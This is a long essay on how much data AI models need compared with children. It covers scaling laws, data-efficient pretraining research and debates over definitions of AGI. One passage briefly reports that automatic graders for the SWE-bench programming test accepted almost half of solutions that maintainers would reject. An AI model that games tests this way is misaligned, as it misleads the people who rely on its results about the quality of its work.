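E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with an infinite amount of text. It isn't zero, because nobody can be sure what follows "She went to the". A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having too few parameters to represent every pattern in the text, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from having seen too little text to find those patterns. DeepMind estimated that a is 0.34 and b is 0.28. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts A/Nᵃ by 21%, and doubling the text cuts B/Dᵇ by 18%.

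In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues showed that these constants fitted DeepMind's own results poorly. Their corrected values for a and b are about 0.348 and 0.366. With their constants, the loss for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, is

1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97.

The loss uses natural logarithms, so a loss of 1 equals 1.44 bits. Most of the loss is unavoidable, and the rest comes in nearly equal parts from the model's limited size and limited data.

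### What infinite size would save

Training a model takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore double the size of the model only by halving the text. At the best balance, making the model slightly larger would help exactly as much as the loss of text would hurt, which happens when

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ.

The size term is then b/a times the data term, so together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ. Now suppose the model becomes infinitely large. The size term disappears, and the developer can cut the text until the data term alone has grown to the old total. The amount of text falls by a factor of

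(1 + b/a)^(1/b).

This is about 8.5 with DeepMind's constants and about 7 with the corrected ones. Patel puts it at roughly 10. The table also shows how much a very large but finite model would save. If today's 5-trillion-parameter models were at the best balance, a model with 100 trillion parameters would be 20 times too large for its budget, and one with a quadrillion would be 200 times too large.

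| Size, relative to the best balance | Data saved, 2022 constants | Data saved, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times as large | 4.5-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 200 times as large | 6.5-fold | 5.7-fold |
| Infinitely large | 8.5-fold | 7.1-fold |

An infinitely large model would need about 190 billion tokens to match Chinchilla. That is still more than 1,400 times as many words as a 13-year-old has encountered.

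Patel's figure applies only to models with the best balance of size and training data, which most current models don't have. Companies often train a fairly small model on far more text than the formula recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, almost 100 times the recommended amount. By the corrected formula, an infinitely large model could match it with 90 billion tokens, about 170 times fewer. Increasing size can therefore reduce the data needed by much more than Patel suggests if the comparison is with a small model like this one. But the infinitely large model would still need about 700 times as many words as a 13-year-old has encountered, just to perform as well as the small model.

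### What the formula can't settle

DeepMind's models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A model with 100 trillion parameters would be more than 6,000 times as large as the largest of them, and a 13-year-old has heard about a fortieth as much language as the smallest training set contained. The formula may not hold so far outside this range.

The formula also describes models that see each piece of text once. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested it on models that go through a small collection many times. Because the formula adds the size term to the data term, it predicts that having less text worsens the performance of small and large models equally. In experiments with 100 to 400 million tokens, having less text worsened the large models' performance more. A formula in which a shortage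 of text limits the benefit of extra parameters fit the results better. If this holds at larger scales, size would help a learner with a child's data even less than Patel calculates.

A more basic limitation is that all these models learn by gradient descent and have similar designs. A different learning method could have different constants, which the formula can't predict. Patel concludes that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether". This seems right if a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, but it leaves open whether the difference lies in the learning algorithm, in what evolution supplied or in how children choose what to attend to.

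Byrnes doesn't believe that the brain is a gigantic language model, partly because the circuits of the cortex look nothing like a language model's layers and partly because he thinks the brain does no true imitation learning, which is what pretraining consists of. But he grants that the idea is coherent. It would explain both why people need less data and why nobody has built a human-level AI yet.

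### Fixed data, unlimited computation

Engineers also want models that need less text, because computation for pretraining grows about fourfold a year while the amount of text on the web grows by about 3%. These estimates are cited in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, by Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford. The team investigated how good a model could get with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words, which is within the range that a person might encounter by age 20.

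The obvious ways to close the gap are to train on the same text repeatedly and to use a larger model. Both stop helping fairly soon because the model begins to overfit, which means it memorizes its training text instead of learning patterns that apply to new text. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

The researchers fixed this by greatly increasing weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. A weight stays large only if training on the text repeatedly increases it. This happens constantly for a pattern found in thousands of sentences but rarely for a quirk of one sentence, so the quirk's effect on the model fades. Developers normally set weight decay to 0.1, but the best value for the largest models was 3.2. With the new settings, larger models again did better than smaller ones.

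Kim's team then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling. The models started from different random weights and saw the text in different orders. Averaging helps because there are often several clues to the right answer, and a single network tends to rely on one. If one network recognizes cars by their wheels and another by their headlights, the pair will recognize a car whose wheels are hidden. The same applies to clues about the next word. Together, three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the team's estimate for a single infinitely large model.

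The team expressed its results as data-efficiency multipliers, or how many times more text the standard method would need to reach the same loss.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one model with 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09 |
| Strong weight decay, one infinitely large model (extrapolated) | 2.29 |
| Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75 |
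| Infinitely many infinitely large models (extrapolated) | 5.17 |

The first two rows support Patel's argument without relying on DeepMind's formula. Going from 1.4 billion parameters to infinity raised the multiplier by only a tenth, so a single model trained this way soon gets nearly everything it can from a small collection of text. The often-quoted multiplier of 5.17 is a prediction for an unreachable limit, and the best multiplier from models that were actually trained is 3.75. The lower losses carried over to ordinary tests, with the best ensemble scoring 9% better on simple science and common-sense questions than the best model trained with standard weight decay.

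The final model doesn't have to be large. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text and then trained a single new model on that text and the original text. The new model was an eighth the size of the ensemble but kept 83% of its advantage.

Hiding some of the words can also reduce memorization. Xu and colleagues trained models to predict the next word both from the normal text and from a copy with random gaps, so the models couldn't rely on memorized wording. Added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text.

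The Michigan team also found that the apparent advantage of diffusion language models was mostly an effect of poor settings. These models learn by filling in hidden words, and earlier studies had found that they learned more from limited text than models that predict the next word. In the team's initial comparison, the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the ordinary model's was 3.88. With strong weight decay, these fell to 3.48 and 3.42. The comparison slightly disadvantages the diffusion model, because its figures are only upper limits on its loss, but the large gap disappeared. A multiplier therefore always depends on how well researchers tuned the standard method, and poor tuning makes the alternatives look better than they are.

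### The Slowrun record

Q Labs, a research group that works on data efficiency, runs a contest called NanoGPT Slowrun, in which participants train the best model they can on 100 million tokens with no limit on computation. In March 2026, qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency. An ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, or 18 billion in total, matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens.

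A later method brought the multiplier to about 12.9. It varies the learning rate and weight decay in cycles so that one training run yields several different models. It trains each new model partly to match the previous one's predictions, then uses a separate sample of text to learn which models to include and how much weight to give each. It matched a strong ensemble with only about a quarter as many passes through the text.

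These numbers aren't directly comparable with Kim's, because the two projects used different text and different standard methods. Both projects show that developers had been getting much less out of their data than they could. The LessWrong essay predicted that methods for closing the data gap would mostly need more computation, and so far they do. Byrnes considers such methods largely irrelevant to comparisons of AI with people, for the same reason that he doesn't count replayed memories as extra data.

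### Making more text from the same text

A model can learn more from a fixed amount of text if it also trains on rewritten versions of it. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, started with 200 million tokens of web text and used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite each document up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. They then trained a 300-million-parameter model on the originals and the rewrites. This gave a multiplier of 1.48 compared with a well-tuned model trained on the originals alone.

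Combining everything derived from one document into a single long "megadoc" worked better. Joining the rewrites together raised the multiplier to 1.64. This worked best with the original at the end, perhaps because a model learns more from reconstructing a detailed text from vaguer versions than from summarizing it. Inserting explanations at up to 32 points in the original, each showing how the next part follows from what came before, raised the multiplier to 1.80. Part of the benefit seems to be that the model can train longer before it overfits.

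Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as much text as the model that learned from its explanations, so those explanations may contain knowledge that isn't in the original documents. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this concern but expect the method to work with a generator trained on the same text, given enough data and computation. One reason they give is that the synthetic text helped more capable models more. Even so, a model that learns from Llama's explanations is indirectly learning from far more text than a child encounters.

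In 2025 Zitong Yang and colleagues avoided outside help with a method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. They trained a model to write one document in their collection from a related one, then used it to generate a large amount of new text. The new text gave up to 60% of the improvement they got from 20 times as much original text. The result is better evidence that a model can extract more from the data it already has, though the generator needed a collection of billions of tokens before it could write anything useful.

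Training data can also come from outside language, but the grids of cells described earlier mainly helped models trained on very little real text.

### Can the gains be combined?

Some of these gains add to one another. Masking helped models that already had strong weight decay, and megadocs helped ensembles. But training a new model on text generated by a single earlier model, which helps on its own, gave no further benefit to an ensemble. Many of the methods work by preventing overfitting, so once one is in use, there is less overfitting left for the next to prevent.

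Suppose, optimistically, that the best ones multiply perfectly:

12.9 (Slowrun) × 1.8 (megadocs) × 1.3 (masking) ≈ 30.

The gap between a 13-year-old and a model trained on 15 trillion tokens is a factor of 115,000. Dividing it by 30 leaves a factor of about 3,800. Multiplying again by Patel's factor for infinite size would make little sense, since Kim's results suggest that larger models and ensembles already capture most of that benefit.

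Another way to see the distance is to ask how low the loss would have to go. In Kim's experiments, the standard method reached 3.75 with 200 million tokens, and the researchers estimate that no amount of text would bring it below about 1.9. The part above 1.9 shrinks slowly as text is added, with an exponent of about 0.235. A multiplier of 100,000 would therefore require dividing that part by

100,000^0.235 ≈ 15,

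which means a loss of about 2.0. The extrapolated best for the combined methods is 3.17. By this measure, a learner 100,000 times as efficient would be getting almost everything there is to get from 200 million tokens.

This target may be too demanding, since a 13-year-old doesn't know most of what Llama 3.1 knows and might predict web text quite badly. But the Slowrun models' more modest results still leave a large gap. With a multiplier of 12.9, their 100 million tokens are equivalent to about 1.3 billion, a seventh of the roughly 9 billion in a public version of GPT-2's training text. GPT-2 could write grammatical paragraphs but easily lost track of what it was writing about, while a 13-year-old can hold a conversation, follow an argument and notice a contradiction.

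Fairly simple changes produced a tenfold improvement within a year or so, which suggests that some progress is possible without a completely new kind of learning, but the results also suggest that a few more changes of the same kind would not be enough. Investors are funding more radical approaches. In January 2026 Flapping Airplanes, a new laboratory, launched with $180 million to look for ways of training models on much less data.

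### Better learners or better data?

Patel doubts that AI companies have made much progress on sample efficiency, even though their models have improved enormously since 2019. One of his reasons is that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He argues that a competitor can copy data by collecting a model's answers but can't easily copy private training methods, so catching up would be harder if those methods mattered most. This is suggestive, but companies could also catch up by reading one another's papers, hiring one another's staff or having the same ideas.

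Patel and Han (2026) tested the question directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose an openly published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections ranged from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted to a much larger one filtered by a program trained to predict which text would be useful. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and text and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

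With the newer text, a model reached the same score using one-twelfth of the computation. The newer recipes reduced computation by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent, so together they would reduce it by a factor of about 44. On a logarithmic scale, roughly two thirds of that reduction came from the data.

These savings are in computation rather than data, and the experiment didn't measure how many fewer tokens a newer recipe needs. It does show that much of the apparent improvement in learning came from better training text. Children also benefit from good material, but theirs isn't selected by a program that has tested what helps them most.

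The experiment was also very small. Its largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, nearly 4 million times fewer than the largest Llama 3.1 model. Patel and Han think careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on bad text. They also point out that much research on model design has made huge training runs possible, for instance by keeping them from breaking down partway through, and that a small experiment can't measure this. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some improvements do little or even harm in small models but become more valuable as training grows. The figure of 3.7 could therefore be much too low for the largest models.

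A recent result suggests that better training recipes can still save a lot of computation at larger scales. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) reported matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the leading open models, with about 50 times less computation, at a cost of roughly half a million dollars. Magic then trained a model with ten times as much computation, and it predicted text better than any publicly available open model. However, a recipe that needs less computation doesn't necessarily need less text.

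### OpenAI's record of its losses

In November 2026 OpenAI published rare evidence about the most capable models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from training a good predictor on a very large amount of data, and that other techniques mainly harness that predictor. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, therefore released the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5. These were measured after pretraining, on OpenAI code that was kept out of the models' training data.

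According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The losses use natural logarithms, so the three models assigned probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% to a typical correct token. Small differences in loss can evidently accompany very large differences in ability.

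The improvement was very uneven. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If models and their training text had kept growing at a constant rate, a scaling law would predict smaller improvements each year. So something changed, though not necessarily the efficiency of learning.

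*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, offers another explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and then two years of ordinary research and the delayed increase in scale reached its models at nearly the same time. This fits how OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around the start of the acceleration. Some of the acceleration could also be a measurement artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of code, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how it divides text into tokens, which can affect the average loss per token.

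OpenAI's chart plots the losses against time. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see them plotted against training computation. To judge sample efficiency, we would also need to know how many tokens each model trained on. Without these figures, we can't tell whether a newer model learned more from each token or just had more tokens and parameters.

For most of the period, pretraining wasn't the main source of progress. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier, but predicted text little better. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which the pretraining loss leaves out. Kaplan (2026) stresses this omission when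 presenting Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends on four measures of ability and reached a compatible conclusion. On three of them, progress was two to three times as fast for reasoning models, which use more reinforcement learning and work through a problem in writing before they answer. Those three measures mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

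Patel sees reinforcement learning as another way to make data, since the model learns from its own successful attempts. On this view, even the progress since 2024 came mostly from more and better data. But a model that generates its own useful practice needs less data from outside. Whether that counts as better learning depends, as with AlphaZero, on whether practice counts as data.

Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, with AI systems contributing to the discoveries. Improvements to the data may be the easiest to automate. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements came from trying different collections of text and measuring the results, which AI systems could do very quickly. That could make models much better without reducing the amount of text they need.

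## Does inefficient learning keep AI from general intelligence?

AI models keep improving even though they still need far more text than a child. Some people conclude that inefficient learning is just expensive, while others think it will keep today's kind of AI from ever becoming generally intelligent. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, announced the beginning of the AGI era, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test. The definition matters because some definitions treat fast learning as the essence of intelligence, while others don't require it.

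### Definitions of general intelligence

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, observes that this definition doesn't require consciousness, emotions or humanlike thought. The definition doesn't require quick learning either, so a system that needed a million examples of every task would qualify if somebody supplied them.

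François Chollet, the co-founder of ARC Prize, takes nearly the opposite view. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks" and treats skill as merely its product. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar amounts of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. In simplified form, each task that a system learns adds to its intelligence in proportion to

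skill reached × difficulty of generalizing ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

By Chollet's formula, a program that masters chess after a thousand games is more intelligent than one that needs ten million. ARC Prize accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that learns less efficiently than people do can't be an AGI in this sense, whatever else it can do. But the ARC games measure only part of Chollet's formula, because their scoring counts a model's moves and leaves out the trillions of tokens it was trained on beforehand.

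*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI on ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points. The abilities are based on a theory that psychologists developed from a century of research on intelligence tests.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
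| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 lost the most points for storing long-term memories, such as the name of someone it met yesterday or a formatting rule that a colleague explained earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 in total and still have a kind of amnesia. Adding up the points hides this problem, whereas the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would be zero for both models.

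The project's website, also called *A Definition of AGI*, still features these two models and no later ones. GPT-6 Astra would probably score much higher on reasoning. Its memory score would depend on whether the notes it writes for itself count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use strength in one area to make up for weakness in another.

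*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that a test psychologists have validated on people may measure something different in a machine. Repeating a list of digits tests a person's memory, for example, but a model may still have the whole list in its prompt.

Google DeepMind's framework also has ten abilities, including learning. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide learning into six kinds, such as learning from rewards, from watching others and from practice. They propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. For each ability, researchers would report what share of the people a system beats.

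Beating the median person at everything is harder than it sounds. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. The true share is higher because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but even if every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be about one in 11.

Burnell and colleagues haven't scored any real system. They say existing tests have large gaps in several areas, including learning. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition to build better tests. So DeepMind's definition clearly includes learning, but DeepMind can't yet measure it well.

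### The argument from slow learning

In November 2025 Yarrow Bouchard made the best-developed case that inefficient learning rules out AGI for now. It has three premises:

1. General intelligence requires the ability to learn new things from little data.
2. Current AI systems can't do this.
3. More data and computation won't give them the ability.

If all three are true, today's methods won't produce AGI. That doesn't mean AGI is far away, because somebody could discover a better method next year. Bouchard therefore also argues that researchers are unlikely to find the missing knowledge soon, and puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under one in 1,000. Byrnes agrees that current methods lack something fundamental but is much more worried than Bouchard that someone will find it.

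Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. Bouchard says it played against itself for 60,000 years. A professional who played for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have 23 years of practice, so the program needed more than 2,500 times as much. The LessWrong essay calculates from DeepMind's paper that AlphaStar played for about 13,300 years, which would reduce the factor to about 570. On either estimate the real factor is higher, because no professional has practised that much.

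### Does general intelligence require fast learning?

Bouchard thinks inefficient learning does keep AI from general intelligence, because the world keeps changing. StarCraft players invent new strategies, and AlphaStar did not learn between matches. Bouchard expects AlphaStar would beat a professional over five games in one sitting but lose over a hundred games in a month, because the human would find its weaknesses. Nobody has held such a match, but some top players suspected that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because it kept facing the same few opponents. When we say a person can play StarCraft, we assume they can cope with a strategy they have never seen.

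Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that a human being wouldn't count as an AGI under the usual idea of the term, since people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning throughout their lives. He finds it more useful to imagine an advanced AI as a brilliant 15-year-old who could learn any job than as a finished mind that already knows how to do them all.

Patel gives the opposing case in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. It would make no sense to train a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. They would be old before they finished and could then work on only one project at a time. But a company can train a model once and spread the cost over billions of sessions:

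cost per task = cost of training ÷ number of tasks + cost of running the model.

Suppose training a person for a job costs $50,000 and the person performs 20,000 tasks in their career. Training then adds $2.50 to the cost of each task. If an AI learns a thousand times less efficiently, its training might cost $50 million. If it performs a billion tasks, training adds only 5 cents to each. The AI's training costs less per task than the person's as long as the AI performs more than 20 million tasks. But if the job is to operate a machine that exists in only one factory, the AI might perform only 1,000 tasks, and training would add $50,000 to each.

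Companies can therefore afford inefficient learning for common work but not for rare work. Frequent change also makes inefficient learning more expensive, because a company that has to retrain its model every year must recover the cost of training from one year's tasks. The LessWrong essay argues that even if models always need 100 times as much data as people, they could still automate jobs quickly. People would keep an advantage only where automation costs more than their wages and the work changes faster than a model can learn it.

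Companies can't buy training data that doesn't exist. Bouchard's example is psychotherapy, where there are almost no recordings of sessions because of privacy concerns. This already makes it hard to teach human students. Patel also doubts that companies can prepare a model for everything that comes up in office work. He thinks even software engineers deal every day with problems unlike any in the training data, and he would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

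The cost argument makes a convincing case that AI could transform the economy without learning quickly, but it doesn't show that a slow learner could be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "replacement AI", for systems that do almost every task better and more cheaply than people. If such systems arrived before AGI, the distinction might not matter much to the people they replaced.

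### What current AI has achieved

AI has now contributed to major proofs in mathematics, so an objection Bouchard raised in 2025 no longer holds. Bouchard asked why language models, after producing trillions of tokens, had not come up with a single correct new idea in any scientific field. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem with a computer-checked proof. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

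These results show that AI can go well beyond its training data, but not that it can learn from little data. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours. If all of them worked the whole time, that is 880,000 hours, or a century of nonstop work. Mathematics suits this approach because a computer can check a proof, so the agents can try a vast number of ideas and keep the ones that work. AGI Society adds that the agents used an unreleased model more capable than Astra, so this proof isn't evidence about Astra's own abilities, although Astra helped verify it.

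Bouchard also considered research one of the jobs AI was least likely to do, because it changes constantly and gives a slow learner little data to adapt with. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks its staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25%).

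The staff chose which tasks to hand over, so these figures don't show how much of all research AI could do. A few hours is also short compared with a project that takes months. But AI's success rate on such tasks has doubled in seven months, which makes it hard to argue that systems that learn slowly can't do research.

The premise that current systems can't learn from little data is also too broad. GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar ARC games in fewer moves than the typical person on almost every level. But it remains plausible that no current AI system can learn a lasting skill in an open-ended job from as little experience as a person needs.

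### Where AI remains weak

GPT-6 Astra scores much lower on tests that resemble ordinary work. AGI Society lists 41.4% on AutomationBench, which according to 吴 is closer to real office procedures, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which tests complex professional tasks. 吴 concludes that Astra can match or beat people when the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, but often fails when the procedure is long and the goal is vague. A low score doesn't prove that slow learning is the cause, since a model can also fail because it clicks the wrong button or lacks necessary information.

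*GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved leave requests indiscriminately. Most people would make these mistakes only once, though this is a single case and many new shops lose money under human managers.

The same article reports that AI can work alone for 12 hours if it needs to succeed only half the time, but for 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time. Sutskever said in 2023 that if language models proved economically disappointing, the reason would be unreliability, because people would have to check everything the models produced. Unreliability is connected to slow learning because a new employee makes many errors but gradually stops making them, whereas a model with frozen weights can improve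 only through its notes or the next round of training. 虎嗅网 similarly observes that Astra invented a shorthand for the ARC games but discards it after each task instead of developing it further.

AI is also weak in robotics, where systems still struggle with complex, open-ended tasks despite millions of hours of demonstrations. The Wozniak Coffee Test, an old proposal for testing general intelligence, requires a machine to enter a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. Passing such a test would be better evidence of general intelligence than another high score in mathematics, because every kitchen is different and the machine would have to find the filters without written directions.

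In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of language models, calls Astra's success on the ARC games impressive but not proof of AGI. He expects it to have plenty of problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and to do better in areas where a computer can check the answers. The scores so far fit this prediction. He thinks the key question is how robustly Astra can work out the rules of a new environment, and no published test settles that.

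### Will more training be enough?

Bouchard gives several reasons why inefficient learning does not keep AI from general intelligence. One starts from a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that expanding the reinforcement learning of language models by as much again as companies already had would take five times the world's electricity output. Models improved enormously over the following year without an expansion close to that size, so either companies learned to use their computing power better or the improvement came from elsewhere.

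More training has apparently also produced a kind of fast learning. The best score on the ARC games rose from below 1% to 99.9% in about six months, and OpenAI hasn't announced a fundamentally new learning method. It might still have one, since Marcus complains that outsiders know little about how the system works. There is less evidence that more training will produce fast learning that lasts, because larger models need only modestly less data and companies still pay experts for examples of individual skills.

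Sutskever thinks the problem is more fundamental. He told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and compared them to an extreme version of a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Most people would expect a better career for a student who also does well but practises for only 100 hours. Sutskever also noted that people learn mathematics and programming reliably even though evolution could not have prepared them for either, which suggested to him that they have a better way of learning. He still expected AI to learn as well as people within 5 to 20 years.

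The proofs and the ARC games show that models now generalize better than this comparison suggests. But a model that scores 98% on research mathematics and 41% on office procedures looks a lot like the first student.

Byrnes and the LessWrong essay agree that some ideas are missing but disagree about how much computation they will require. According to the essay, most ways of learning more from less data, including world models, replay and synthetic text, need extra computation. The one exception it names is training first on artificial grids of cells, which it says saves both data and computation. The essay still predicts that training an AGI would take at least 1,000 times the computing power of the best consumer graphics card. Byrnes thinks one such card could be enough.

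A card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about three years to match 30 years of a brain's computing by Carlsmith's low estimate, and about 300 years by the middle one. Byrnes's guess is therefore right only if the brain's useful computation is near the low end or if someone can write software that wastes less computation than the brain does. However, the essay judges an undiscovered algorithm by the resources that known ones need, which is weak evidence.

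This matters for policy as well as science. If the essay is right, governments could monitor AGI development by tracking large data centres, but if Byrnes is right, anyone with a gaming computer could eventually build AGI.

Alison Gopnik, whose blicket detector experiments were described earlier, thinks children do something different in kind from AI models, because they explore the world to find out how it works, while models mostly pass on what people have already written. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes her as saying that a truly intelligent computer should "learn about the world like a human child". Her team gave four-year-olds virtual machines that lit up only for certain combinations of blocks, and compared the children with the AI models of the time.

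In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) compares AI to the folk tale of stone soup. Travellers promise to make soup from nothing but a stone, then persuade the villagers to improve it with carrots, onions and meat. In her comparison, AI companies say that their algorithms produce intelligence, while millions of people supply the text, the corrections and the carefully worded prompts. The Templeton Foundation reports that she rejects the rival story of AI as a golem, an artificial being that may escape its makers' control, because it doesn't describe what current systems do.

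The tale describes pretraining well, but it fits poorly with agents that discover new proofs or learn a game by experimenting with it, as Gopnik's four-year-olds did with the machines. Her view is more persuasive about where the questions come from. A company chose the Navier–Stokes problem for the agents, whereas toddlers find out what happens when a cup falls off a table without being told to.

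### Does a complicated brain mean that AGI is far away?

Some people argue that AI is far from general intelligence because of the brain's complexity, not because of how models perform. The brain may have thousands of mechanisms that AI lacks, and its wiring keeps changing. If general intelligence requires many of these features, engineers have barely started building it.

The standard reply is that evolution found a complicated way to fly, but aeroplanes do it more simply, without feathers or flapping wings. Much of a bird's complexity also has nothing to do with flight, since a wing has to grow from an egg and heal after an injury. The brain similarly has to build itself, repair itself and run on 20 watts. Its complexity therefore doesn't prove that a simpler design would fail.

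The comparison has limits. The pioneers of flight knew what they were trying to achieve and could measure lift and drag in a wind tunnel, whereas AI researchers don't agree on a definition of general intelligence, and DeepMind is still looking for good tests of learning. An aeroplane can carry hundreds of people across an ocean, but it can't do everything a bird does, such as land on a twig or find its own food. Similarly, engineers may not need to copy any of the brain's details if AGI means doing most economically valuable work. But if it means learning from as little data as a child, some of those details might be essential, though no experiment has yet shown that complicated neurons reduce the amount of data a learner needs.

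The genome is too small to hold a trained brain, but it could easily describe thousands of mechanisms. This is a reason to doubt that a single elegant idea will be enough, though it doesn't let us estimate how many years the work will take.

### Could AI find the missing efficiency?

According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency. The researchers could discover how to make learning efficient even though they would lack that ability themselves, just as natural selection, an extraordinarily slow process, produced brains that learn fast. But natural selection took hundreds of millions of years of trial and error, so the companies will have to find a quicker route.

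In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automated researchers in a data centre would fail because nobody gets good at solving problems without access to those problems. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects an isolated AI laboratory to keep improving at its own tests without getting much better at anything else. This already happens on a small scale. The people who maintain the software used in SWE-bench, a programming test, would have rejected almost half of the solutions that its automatic graders accepted.

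Reed also thinks that greater sample efficiency would help less than people expect, because most jobs leave no usable record for a model to learn from. There are plenty of books about negotiation but few complete records of negotiations, and training on the books is like teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. He argues that the automated researchers couldn't simply invent an algorithm for learning on the job either, because they would need a wide range of real problems to find out which algorithm worked best.

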